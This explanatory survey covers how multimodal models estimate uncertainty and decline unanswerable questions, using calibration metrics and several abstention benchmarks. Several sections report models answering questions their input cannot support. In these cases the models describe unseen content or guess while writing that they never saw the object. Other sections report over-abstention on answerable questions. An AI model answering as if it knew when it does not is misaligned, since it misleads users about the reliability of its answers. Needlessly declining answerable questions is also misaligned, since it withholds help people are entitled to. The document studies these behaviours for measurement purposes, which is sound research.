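# Calibrated "I don't know" in Multimodal Generative Models: How Uncertainty Is Surfaced and Why Pretraining Can Make Models Generalise Too Far

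## What would it mean for a multimodal model to know what it does not know?

A multimodal generative model is a machine-learning system that generates output and handles more than one kind of data, such as text, images and video. Some answer questions about a photograph, while others make a picture from a written description. Both kinds tend to produce something fluent or realistic even when they have little information to work from. Researchers call this output a hallucination when it is false or the input does not support it. A model can instead abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks enough knowledge or evidence. This is different from refusing a harmful request.

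A multimodal model knows what it does not know to the extent that something in its output or internal workings separates the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, and that it answers or abstains accordingly. Knowing in this sense does not imply awareness, and researchers can test for it.

### From an image to an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the three usual parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers (a vector). An image must therefore also be converted into a sequence of vectors.

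*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, encodes images. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, and a projection gives the remaining 256 vectors the width that the language model requires. The language model then processes them like any other vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the similar Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors sit in the language model's context just as word vectors do.

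Each of Gemma 3's 256 image tokens covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so small print that a person could read in the photograph may be lost in the averaging. Newer designs let the user choose between finer detail and less computation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models whose maximum number of tokens per image can be set from 70 to 1,120. It also describes a version that drops the vision encoder and projects raw patches straight into the language model.

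The language model answers by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picking one, appending it and repeating. The probabilities always sum to one, so some token ranks highest no matter how little the image supports it. The model produces "I don't know" by the same procedure, so that response competes for probability with answers such as "a red bus".

### From noise to a picture

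Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models. Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, give a short account of how they work. Training starts from real images and adds noise by degrees. At time t the noisy image is

x_t = a_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε

where x_0 is the original, ε is random noise, and the coefficients a_t and σ_t set how much of each remains. A neural network learns in which direction to change a noisy image so that it becomes more probable, given the caption. Generation runs the process backwards: it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, with the user's prompt steering the network. The model in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) takes 25 such steps. Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the image to save computation.

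For the same prompt, a diffusion model produces different pictures from different initial noise, but it always produces a picture. It also provides no ready-made measure of confidence, because it does not explicitly compute how probable its finished image is. Franchi and colleagues point out that this probability would be hard to use anyway, since a change in brightness could shift it a great deal without changing the content.

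### How training proceeds

Self-supervised pretraining comes first and takes most of the data. The model learns from unlabelled material through a task built from that material, such as predicting the next token of a text or matching two views of an image. Many vision encoders learn from a related task, matching images with their captions. For its Qwen3-VL models, Qwen (2025) reports training the connecting network alone on 67 billion tokens, and the whole model in two stages of about a trillion tokens each and on 100 billion tokens of very long inputs. The label "pretraining" also covers some labelled data, because Qwen's mixture includes questions about images with their answers.

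The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. Qwen3-VL then learns from stronger models, which is called distillation. Its final stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward makes the good ones more likely. This last stage can use very few tokens. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a VLM that received 16.81 billion tokens of fine-tuning and 0.006 billion of reinforcement learning. Token counts are a poor measure of influence, though, because a short final stage can change behaviour a lot.

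Very little pretraining data shows anyone declining to answer. Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), who introduce a benchmark of 178,000 questions about images in *Certainly Uncertain*, note that most internet data concern situations that involve no uncertainty. Captions describe what is in a picture and hardly ever mention what nobody could make out. The next-token objective does not help either. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* observes that this objective gives a model no incentive to preserve the image content held in its visual tokens.

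### Three kinds of not knowing

If a model is shown a photograph of a parked car from the side and asked for its number plate, the image does not contain the evidence needed to answer. Another photograph would help, because improving the model would not supply the missing information.

When a model cannot identify the species of a rare beetle in a sharp photograph, the evidence is complete but the model lacks the fact. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, consider this case more insidious than blurred or corrupted images, which they say research on refusal in VLMs has focused on too much. The line between what a model can and cannot answer reliably, its knowledge boundary, differs from model to model. Song and colleagues locate it by sampling ten answers to each question and counting the fact as known if at least seven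 are correct.

Finally, when a photograph shows a coin in mid-air, the question "Heads or tails?" has no determinate answer at the moment of the picture. "What is the man holding?" also has no determinate answer when the photograph shows three men, but the user could fix that by saying which man they mean.

The usual vocabulary has two categories for these three cases. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, whereas aleatoric uncertainty lies in the situation itself and would remain even with more training data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both, but a dictionary can settle only the second. Uncertainty about the beetle is therefore epistemic,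 and uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric. In Franchi and colleagues' examples from image generation, a prompt naming a politician the model has never seen causes epistemic uncertainty, while the typo "fis", which could yield a fish or a fist, causes aleatoric uncertainty.

The number plate fits neither category well, though respectable definitions support both. Chandu and colleagues class missing image details as epistemic uncertainty because the model lacks information. Yet no amount of training will reveal a plate that this photograph does not show. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) compares several schools of thought, one of which counts uncertainty as aleatoric precisely when the input lacks the features needed for a prediction.

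The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is hard to draw even outside borderline cases. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) remarks that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict its landing better than chance, so the toss is irreducibly uncertain only within a chosen model of the situation. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the label can also change from one turn of a conversation to the next, because a question that looks hopelessly ambiguous becomes answerable once the system asks what the user meant. They also cite measurements in which supposedly separate estimates of the two uncertainties, taken from the same classifier, rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

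*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more of the same data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Photographs can illustrate the construction. Suppose that all boxes of a certain brand hold the same object, either a cup or a bowl, and that every training photograph shows a closed box. By the standard mathematical measure, the uncertainty about the contents is wholly epistemic, because anyone who knew what the brand sells would have none. Yet more photographs of closed boxes would never reduce it, while one photograph of an open box would remove it. Young therefore proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove.

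*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also finds the two-way scheme too simple. The terms are still useful shorthand, but for abstention, the cause of the uncertainty and its remedy matter more than the category. Another photograph could help with the car, and an expert or a search could help with the beetle, but for the coin the model can only give an accurate probability.

### Measuring confidence

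Whatever the cause of the doubt, a system needs some number that reflects it. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the answers given at 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

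ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score reflects both this ranking and calibration. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

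Suppose a VLM names the bird in ten photographs and gets seven right. The table shows three ways it might report its confidence in those ten answers, with one bin for each distinct confidence value.

| Style of report | Confidence on the 7 right answers | Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all | 70% on all | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Inflated | 99% on all | 90% on all | 0.277 | 1 | 0.243 |
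| Sorted | 100% on five, 40% on two | 40% on all | 0 | 0.857 | 0.12 |

The flat report is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out mistakes. The inflated report ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it attaches 90% to answers that are all false. (Its ECE would be 0.263 with both values in a single bin, because ECE depends partly on the binning.) *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) mentions that the Brier score splits into a calibration part and a "refinement" part, which reflects how well the report sorts answers into groups with different success rates. The flat report's score of 0.21 comes entirely from poor refinement, while the inflated report's 0.243 comes entirely from miscalibration.

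The inflated report is easier to repair than the flat one. Someone with a set of checked answers could make it perfect by relabelling 99% as 100% and 90% as 0%. No relabelling helps the flat report, because it gives every answer the same number. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, notes more generally that any correction that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the AUROC unchanged.

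Real models show the same independence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC across language models was generally low, and in some cases close to zero. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify when it should abstain.

### A signal, a threshold and the willingness to act

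In selective answering, a system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident answers are more often correct, also lowers risk.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, measured this trade-off for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. With no confidence threshold, the system answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. With a threshold of 0.71 on the model's stated confidence, it answered 63.7% and got 9.4% of those wrong. At 0.92 the error rate was 1.9%, but that was one mistake in only 52 answers.

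How well a model's uncertainty signal separates right answers from wrong ones limits what any abstention threshold can achieve. In a text-only test, Grimbly found that a model could answer 7.6% of questions in African languages while keeping to its English error rate. Recalibration that left the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged did not raise this figure.

A confidence signal can also change too little when evidence is removed. When Ortiz cut the video frames from as many as 18 to 6, stated confidence fell by only about 3%. This is limited evidence of a failure, because the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, and calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, not the number of frames. The run in which the model saw only the first half of each video is better evidence. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of the chosen option fell only from 0.871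 to 0.861.

The best threshold depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. If a right answer about a bird earns one point, a wrong one loses four and silence scores zero, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%. With that threshold, the sorted report on the ten photographs leads to five answers, all correct, for five points. The flat report leads to silence and zero points, which is still better than losing five points by answering everything. The inflated report leads to ten answers and that five-point loss, although a threshold of 95% would have earned seven points. A good ranking is therefore enough only for someone who can tune the threshold on questions with known answers, while anyone who wants to read "80%" at face value also needs calibration.

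A good uncertainty signal and a sensible threshold don't help if the system answers anyway. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found that a VLM's internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions quite well. Yet open models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on their own, compared with 78.0% when the prompt explicitly asked whether the question could be answered. He and Chen suspect that training overwhelmingly rewards giving an answer. This is still a hypothesis, but it is plausible given what the training data contain.

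Software outside the model can decide when to abstain. In Ortiz's set-up, it withheld every answer below the threshold and ignored the model's own flag for abstaining. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that simple rules based on confidence did better than leaving the decision to three leading VLMs under standard prompts. The other option is to train the model to hedge or abstain. Google DeepMind writes that adding examples of hedging and refusal after pretraining improved Gemma 4's factual accuracy without harming its other results.

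A model that is willing to abstain but has no signal of which answers are likely to be wrong will also make false abstentions, declining questions it could have answered correctly from what it was given. If the model with the flat report learned to say "I don't know" to half of the ten photographs, it would have to choose them at random. On average, it would withhold 3.5 right answers to avoid 1.5 wrong ones, and its error rate on the rest would still be 30%.

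## How often do multimodal models decline when they should?

Multimodal models seldom decline when they should unless the prompt mentions that option. Without such a prompt, most VLMs abstain on fewer than half of the questions that the image cannot answer, and many abstain on fewer than a fifth. Telling models that they may say "I don't know" raises the rate a lot, though some then also decline questions that the image does answer. The measured rates depend partly on how researchers built the questions.

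### Questions that give themselves away

A test of abstention needs questions that nobody could answer from the image, mixed with ordinary ones. The easy way to get them is to make answerable questions unanswerable, for example by deleting the right option from a multiple-choice list, blanking out a cell in a table or swapping in an unrelated picture. But if most of the altered questions share a phrase, a model can learn to abstain whenever that phrase appears, without using the picture.

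He and Chen checked three existing benchmarks for such leaks. They gave an open VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, either the text of each question or its image, but not both, and recorded the model's internal vector at the point where it would have begun to answer. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from that vector whether the full question was answerable. If answerability depends on how the text and image fit together, a probe with access to only one of them should do no better than guessing.

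On the benchmark MM-UPD, the text-only probe was right 90.2% of the time, and 99.8% on the part where the correct option had been deleted. In another part, which pairs questions with unrelated images, the text contained no clues, but the image-only probe reached 74.7%. On the table questions of a second benchmark, TUBench, the blanked-out cells were so conspicuous that the image-only probe reached 99.7%. The third, UNK-VQA, had almost no such clues, and the text-only probe scored 54.0%, about the same as always guessing "unanswerable".

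A leak does not prove that any VLM exploits it. The probe learned its cue from labelled examples, but a VLM tested without special training was never given the labels. The risk is greater when developers train a model on one part of a benchmark and test it on another, because the model can then improve its score by learning the cue.

He and Chen's own benchmark, VAD-R (September 2026), uses unedited photographs. A large Qwen model wrote questions about counts, attributes such as colour, the position of objects, and visible text. He and Chen then removed the questions whose answerability a text-only probe could easily predict, which cut the pool from 30,386 to 8,357. A second Qwen model checked the 4,066 remaining unanswerable questions against their photographs and passed only 926. Adding an equal number of answerable questions brought the benchmark to 1,852. In 52% of the unanswerable questions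 the relevant detail is too small or too coarse, and in 44% something hides it (one question can have both problems).

On the finished test questions, the text-only and image-only probes both scored about 48%, no better than chance. This is partly because the filter and the final check used the same model's internal vectors, so a different model might still detect a cue. A human expert audited the labels on 100 test questions, confirming 93, rejecting six and calling one borderline.

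### Asking a question, and asking whether it has an answer

He and Chen tested eight open and three closed models on 300 of these questions, half of them unanswerable. In the direct condition, a model received only the photograph and the question. In the judgement condition, the prompt asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image alone, and the model had to reply yes or no.

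| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions (direct) | Rejects unanswerable questions (judgement) | Rejects answerable questions (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
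| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |

In the direct condition, the models rarely abstained. The open models answered every answerable question, and the closed ones declined only 2% of them. On unanswerable questions, the open models' abstention rates ranged from zero for the old LLaVA-v1.5-13B to 23.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. The models did worst on counting, where none abstained on more than 13% of the unanswerable questions. The four Qwen models did much better on position, where they abstained on at least two thirds of the unanswerable questions, although there were only 24 of these.

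In the judgement condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught almost every unanswerable question but also rejected most of the answerable ones. A high catch rate means little by itself, because a program that always replied "no" would catch all 150 unanswerable questions. GPT-5.4-mini caught fewer but was far more useful, since it wrongly rejected only about one answerable question in ten.

Even so, most of the improvement was real. The closed models' average rejection rate was 63 percentage points higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones in the judgement condition, compared with 14 points higher in the direct condition.

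Some of the wrong rejections may also have been sensible, because "answerable" here means that the photograph supports an answer, not that a given model can find it. If a model would have miscounted the birds on a wire, declining to count them was the better choice. Qwen3.6-27B rejected 96.7% of the unanswerable questions when asked to judge, but this result deserves some suspicion because the same model had earlier decided which unanswerable questions entered the benchmark.

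### One score for answering and abstaining

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tried to measure both whether models answer when they can and whether they decline when they can't. They used a physics simulator to generate 1,404 pairs of nearly identical cases, the first answerable and the second not. In 202 pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome in the second video. In another 500, the second video stops before an unpredictable event has finished, for example while a die is still tumbling and the question is which colour will land on top. The remaining 702 keep the video the same and change the question to one that has no answer.

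In the wall and early-stop pairs, both videos come with the same question, so its wording cannot give the answer away. The pairs are less protected against visual shortcuts, because a model trained on them could learn to abstain whenever it saw a wall or a short clip. The benchmark is therefore safer to use for testing than for training.

The benchmark's score is

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

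Accuracy is the share of answerable cases the model gets right, and false abstention is the share of them on which it abstains. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable cases on which it abstains. The four models used to illustrate the formula are invented.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Abstention recall | False abstention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 × 0 = 0 |
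| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Abstains at random half the time | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.40 × 0 = 0 |
| Abstains selectively | 70% | 60% | 10% | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 |

A model scores above zero only if it abstains selectively. The formula counts each false abstention twice, since it lowers both accuracy and the term in brackets. The score also combines the ability to abstain when appropriate with the ability to answer correctly, so a model that abstained perfectly but got only 70% of the answerable cases right could not exceed 0.70. Pramono and colleagues call this the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, although it does not measure calibration in the usual sense because it does not use the model's stated confidence.

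Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models from five families and had a panel of three language models judge whether each response was an abstention. When the prompt did not mention abstaining, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall score, 0.292. It got 63% of the answerable cases right and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones. (Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.30 because the published score is the mean of separate scores for the four kinds of pair.) GPT-5 Pro got 72% of the answerable cases right but abstained on only 18% of the unanswerable ones, and scored 0.126. GPT-5 Mini abstained on 3% of the unanswerable cases.

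These figures may slightly overstate the models' tendency to answer when they should abstain. The standard prompt told the model that it was part of a robot, that its output would guide real-time control, and that it should finish with a final answer. A reader could reasonably take this to mean that an answer was required.

For each of six models, Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 answers given when the model should have abstained. In 87% to 99% of them, the model described something the video did not show. Guessing and labelling the answer as a guess would have been a much milder fault.

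Longer reasoning before the answer had no consistent effect on how often models abstained. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable cases with reasoning on and 34% with it off. In the Qwen3-VL family, the reasoning version abstained less often than the ordinary one, at 29% compared with 38%.

### What permission to abstain changes

Pramono and colleagues also ran every model with an extra sentence in the prompt telling it to reply "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence was insufficient. Among the 14 models of the three main families (Gemini, Qwen and GPT), abstention recall rose by a median factor of 2.6. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with a small reasoning budget, recall rose from 30% to 86%, while false abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.9% and accuracy barely changed. Its score of 0.568 was the highest in the study.

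The same sentence helped the small open models much less. Gemma 4 E4B abstained on 76% of the unanswerable cases, up from 43%, but its false abstentions rose from 2.8% to 25.6%. Its score therefore increased only from 0.160 to 0.215. Qwen3-VL 8B's score hardly changed.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* reports a similar experiment. Its benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 items from two older collections. One consists of exam questions with figures, mostly in science, engineering and medicine, and the other of questions about long documents. The researchers made roughly half the items unanswerable by masking a figure, removing a page, inserting a contradiction or otherwise spoiling the item. Under a standard prompt, GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of the unanswerable exam questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.2%.

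The researchers then added a clause that warned of consequences for wrong answers. On the exam questions, abstention rose to 37.2% for GPT-5 and 41.7% for Sonnet. On the documents, Sonnet's abstention rose from 17.0% to 71.2%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell modestly. On the exam questions, Sonnet lost one point and GPT-5 lost six and a half, and on the documents Sonnet lost about three.

Another option is to have a separate verifier decide whether to abstain. In one MM-AQA set-up, a second copy of the model reads the first copy's answer and justification, then either approves the answer or replaces it with "I don't know". For Sonnet on the exam questions, this raised abstention on the unanswerable items from 1.2% to 82.9% but lowered accuracy on the answerable ones from 60.7% to 38.2%. The effect was smaller for GPT-5, which abstained on 61.7% of the unanswerable items and fell from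 68.3% to 53.6% accuracy on the answerable ones.

Accuracy alone makes the verifier look worse than it is. The published rates imply that the two copies of Sonnet together declined about half of the answerable exam questions. Accuracy fell by 22.5 points, but the share of answerable questions answered wrongly also fell, from about 39% to about 12%. That trade-off might be worthwhile for someone reading a drug label, but probably not for a homework helper.

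Letting the two copies argue for up to three rounds did not remove the trade-off between accuracy and abstention. With GPT-5 on the exam questions, accuracy partly recovered to 59.1% with the longer exchange, but abstention fell to 45.8%. No configuration in the study exceeded 65% on both accuracy for answerable questions and abstention for unanswerable ones.

Models rarely decline spontaneously, but prompting works well enough to rule out the simplest explanation, that they cannot tell the two kinds of question apart. Pramono and colleagues, like He and Chen, then looked for the distinction inside the models. Prompting is limited as a practical remedy because the prompt's author must foresee that the evidence might be missing and find a wording that does not make the particular model decline too often.

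### Broken questions and missing evidence

Models abstain much more often when the question is faulty than when the visual input lacks needed information. TRAPSBench tests faulty questions by asking something absurd about a complete video, such as the weight of a colour. In scenes with unpredictable outcomes, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL abstained on 82.3% of the faulty questions but only 12.9% of the videos that stopped too early. For GPT-5 Pro, the figures were 23.8% and 0.4%. Across all 16 models, the median ratio between the two rates was about four to one.

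The gap was much smaller in the scenes with a wall, where GPT-5 Pro abstained on 28.6% of the unanswerable questions about the complete video and 23.7% of those about hidden outcomes. The questions about the complete video also differed in these scenes. They asked for details that the video could not reveal, so their wording alone did not show that they were unanswerable.

The exact ratios are unreliable. They come from a single earlier evaluation, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 24.5% of the videos that stopped early, compared with 42.7% in the later set of three runs. Pramono and colleagues note that providers can change a model without changing its name. Ratios also become very large when the smaller number is close to zero, which is why one GPT-5 variant has a published ratio of 197 to one.

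MM-AQA suggests that the split between text and image only partly explains how often models abstain. With the stern clause and step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet abstained on 78.5% of exam questions that the researchers had rewritten to be unanswerable, but on only 26.2% of those where they had masked or cropped the figure. This gap agrees with TRAPSBench. On document questions, however, Sonnet abstained 86.4% of the time when the researchers had removed the evidence, but only 37.6% when they had planted a contradiction.

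Removing a page also takes away evidence, and the model did well in that case. *Knowing When Not to Answer* proposes that models abstain when the gap is explicit and try to repair the input when something usable seems to remain. A half-masked diagram still has lines and labels to reason from, and a contradictory caption still contains a number. This explanation fits both halves of MM-AQA, but it is post hoc and based on a single model.

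*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these benchmarks, shows a similar pattern. It tested 28 models on 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 images. Each question needs context from outside the image, rests on a false premise, is vague, or is subjective or philosophical. The models refused 21.3% of the time on average, ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. These two models are similarly large, and size explained only about a fifth of the variation in refusal rates among the open models.

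On a sample of 1,000 of these questions, five models refused, on average, 66.6% of those with a false premise, 30.4% of those that needed outside context, 12.2% of the vague ones and 3.5% of the subjective ones. One false-premise question asked how elephants shown in a warm landscape keep warm in a blizzard.

The last figure is weak evidence of a failure. One of the subjective questions is whether a photograph of elephants evokes a sense of the interconnectedness of all living beings, and a thoughtful reply need not be a refusal. Such questions make up about a third of the benchmark.

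MoHoBench's average is hard to compare with those of the other benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it, which favours questions that models get wrong, and they then tested those same five models among others. Every question is also unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. MoHoBench therefore shows how often models refuse a set of hard cases, but not whether they refuse only when they should.

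Zhu and colleagues' experiment with damaged images is more informative, because it compares each model with itself. They added two kinds of random noise to the pictures and repeated the questions. All five models refused less often, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Lowering the contrast had mixed effects. They suggest that noisy images still contain scattered patterns that lead models to answer. Refusals should not have fallen, since noise cannot make an unanswerable question answerable.

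### When the model must look for the evidence itself

In all these tests, the researchers choose what the model sees, but a household robot or wearable assistant has to decide for itself when it has seen enough. Liu, Li and colleagues studied this situation in *Seeking in Space* (November 2026) with 23 models, including some recent ones. Each episode places the model at one viewpoint in a scan of a real indoor space. The model can make up to 40 moves, receives a new photograph after each successful one, and then answers several questions about distances and directions between objects. It is allowed to reply that it cannot determine an answer.

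For 63 of the questions, Liu and colleagues masked every view of an object needed for the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 63. It also had the highest total score of any model, 74.0%, because it attempted every answerable question and did well on them. Its failure to abstain does not seem to come from overlooking the missing objects. In 37.4% of its episodes, Opus wrote that it had never seen a particular object and then answered anyway, in one case adding that two of its answers were guesses.

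Guessing was a good strategy in this test, because declining an answerable question earned nothing and only about one question in 15 was unanswerable. Guesses also had decent odds, since Opus scored 44.1% with no images, compared with 28.0% for random choices. But a user who receives only the final answers cannot tell which are guesses and which are measurements. When Liu and colleagues gave Opus a route that showed everything except the masked objects, it declined nine of the 63 questions.

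GPT-6.1 Terra rejected 84.1% of the unanswerable questions and attempted only 60.8% of the answerable ones. It scored 87.1% on those attempts, compared with 79.2% for Opus, but its total score was 55.1%.

Many of Terra's abstentions on answerable questions look reasonable on inspection. The test keeps only the first image and the eight latest ones in the model's context, and Terra walked for a long time, so it often lost sight of what it had found. It declined 71.1% of the questions whose evidence had dropped out in this way and was accurate on the rest. These are not clear false abstentions, because the model no longer had the images from which to answer. (Opus lost very little accuracy when images dropped out, so the information was recoverable in principle, perhaps from notes that the model had made on the way.)

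Liu and colleagues also compared how often models declined when they had found the evidence and when they had not. GLM-4.6V-Flash rejected 60.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined about 30% of the answerable ones, whether or not it had found the evidence. Cambrian-S and Kimi-VL declined more often when they had found the evidence than when they had not. GPT-6.1 Terra came closest to declining only when it should.

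A missing object is a gap in the evidence, but models also have gaps in their knowledge. The most current figures on those come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall without pictures. Jackson, Keating and colleagues drew its 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One of the published results is a model's guessing rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it does not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gives 20 wrong answers and declines 20, its guessing rate is 50%.

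Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). A month earlier, it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

Leading models thus differ more than tenfold in how often they guess. A low rate alone is not enough evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can reach zero by declining every question, including those it would have answered correctly. Readers also need the share of correct answers to interpret the rate, just as they need false abstention to interpret abstention recall.

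Models that decline factual questions they cannot answer do not reliably do the same for questions about images. Claude Opus 5.5 declined half of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, but in the room scans it declined none of the questions about objects it had no way of seeing.

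## Which visible signs of confidence track whether an answer is right?

Agreement among repeated answers is often the best visible sign that a VLM is right, although the probabilities of the words it produces sometimes work as well and take much less computation. A model's stated confidence tends to be less reliable, especially in small models. All these signals can fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. For questions about images, researchers have therefore started to alter the image and measure how much the answer changes.

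### Five signals and what they cost

As a VLM writes an answer, it computes a probability for each token it picks. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, takes the average:

token confidence = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T) ÷ T

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t is the probability of token t given the image, the question and the tokens before it. Another version multiplies the token probabilities to get the probability of the whole answer. These numbers need no extra model runs, but some providers hide them. They also depend on wording, because a model with high confidence that a picture shows a sofa may still split its probability between "sofa" and "couch".

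Checking how often a model gives an answer with the same meaning when asked again avoids the wording problem. In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) first generated a reference answer by having the model always take its most probable token. They then drew ten more answers, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, and used a small language model to judge how many meant the same as the reference. The share that match is the confidence score. This method works without access to probabilities, but it takes eleven answers instead of one.

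Semantic entropy uses the same samples without a reference answer. It groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

H = −Σ q_k × ln q_k

where q_k is the share of answers in group k. The result is 0 if all ten answers agree and about 2.30 if all ten differ.

Self-judgement means asking the model in a second turn whether the answer it just gave is right, which takes one short extra call. Stated confidence takes even less computation, since the model writes "certain" or "90%" next to its answer.

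### Ten answers about a photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a musician on a distant stage, and a user asks a model which instrument she is playing. The reference answer is "violin". In ten further samples, the model answers "violin" four times, "fiddle" twice, "viola" three times and "cello" once.

| Group | Answers | Share q | −q × ln q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin, fiddle | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Viola | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
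| Cello | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Agreement is 60% and semantic entropy is 0.90. Without the grouping, "fiddle" would count as a separate answer, so agreement would fall to 40% and entropy would rise to 1.28. If the other four answers had been four different instruments, agreement would still be 60%, but entropy would be 1.23.

The grouping can also go wrong. If the language model that compares the answers treated "viola" as another word for "violin", agreement would rise to 90% and entropy would fall to 0.33, which would hide the most likely mistake. Even when the grouping is correct, 60% agreement does not mean a 60% chance of being right. Someone has to test the model on questions with known answers to see how often answers with that level of agreement are right.

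### The signals compared

Ding and colleagues tested three open VLMs on about 500 questions from each of three datasets: Visual7W (basic visual understanding), MMMU Pro (expert-level questions) and Dyn-VQA (questions that need outside or recent knowledge). They reduced every signal to "confident" or "unconfident". Their main measure, alignment, is the share of questions on which the model was either confident and right or unconfident and wrong. The table averages the published figures over the three datasets.

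| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 66.7% | 74.6% | 65.2% |
| Agreement among ten samples | 54.9% | 75.9% | 68.3% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 61.2% | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| Self-judgement in a second turn | 47.9% | 33.4% | 36.7% |

Self-judgement did worst for all three models. On Dyn-VQA, Qwen endorsed a wrong answer on 67% of all questions under self-judgement, and on 14% when it stated its confidence together with the answer. Ding and colleagues suggest that an answer already in the conversation misleads the model into affirming it.

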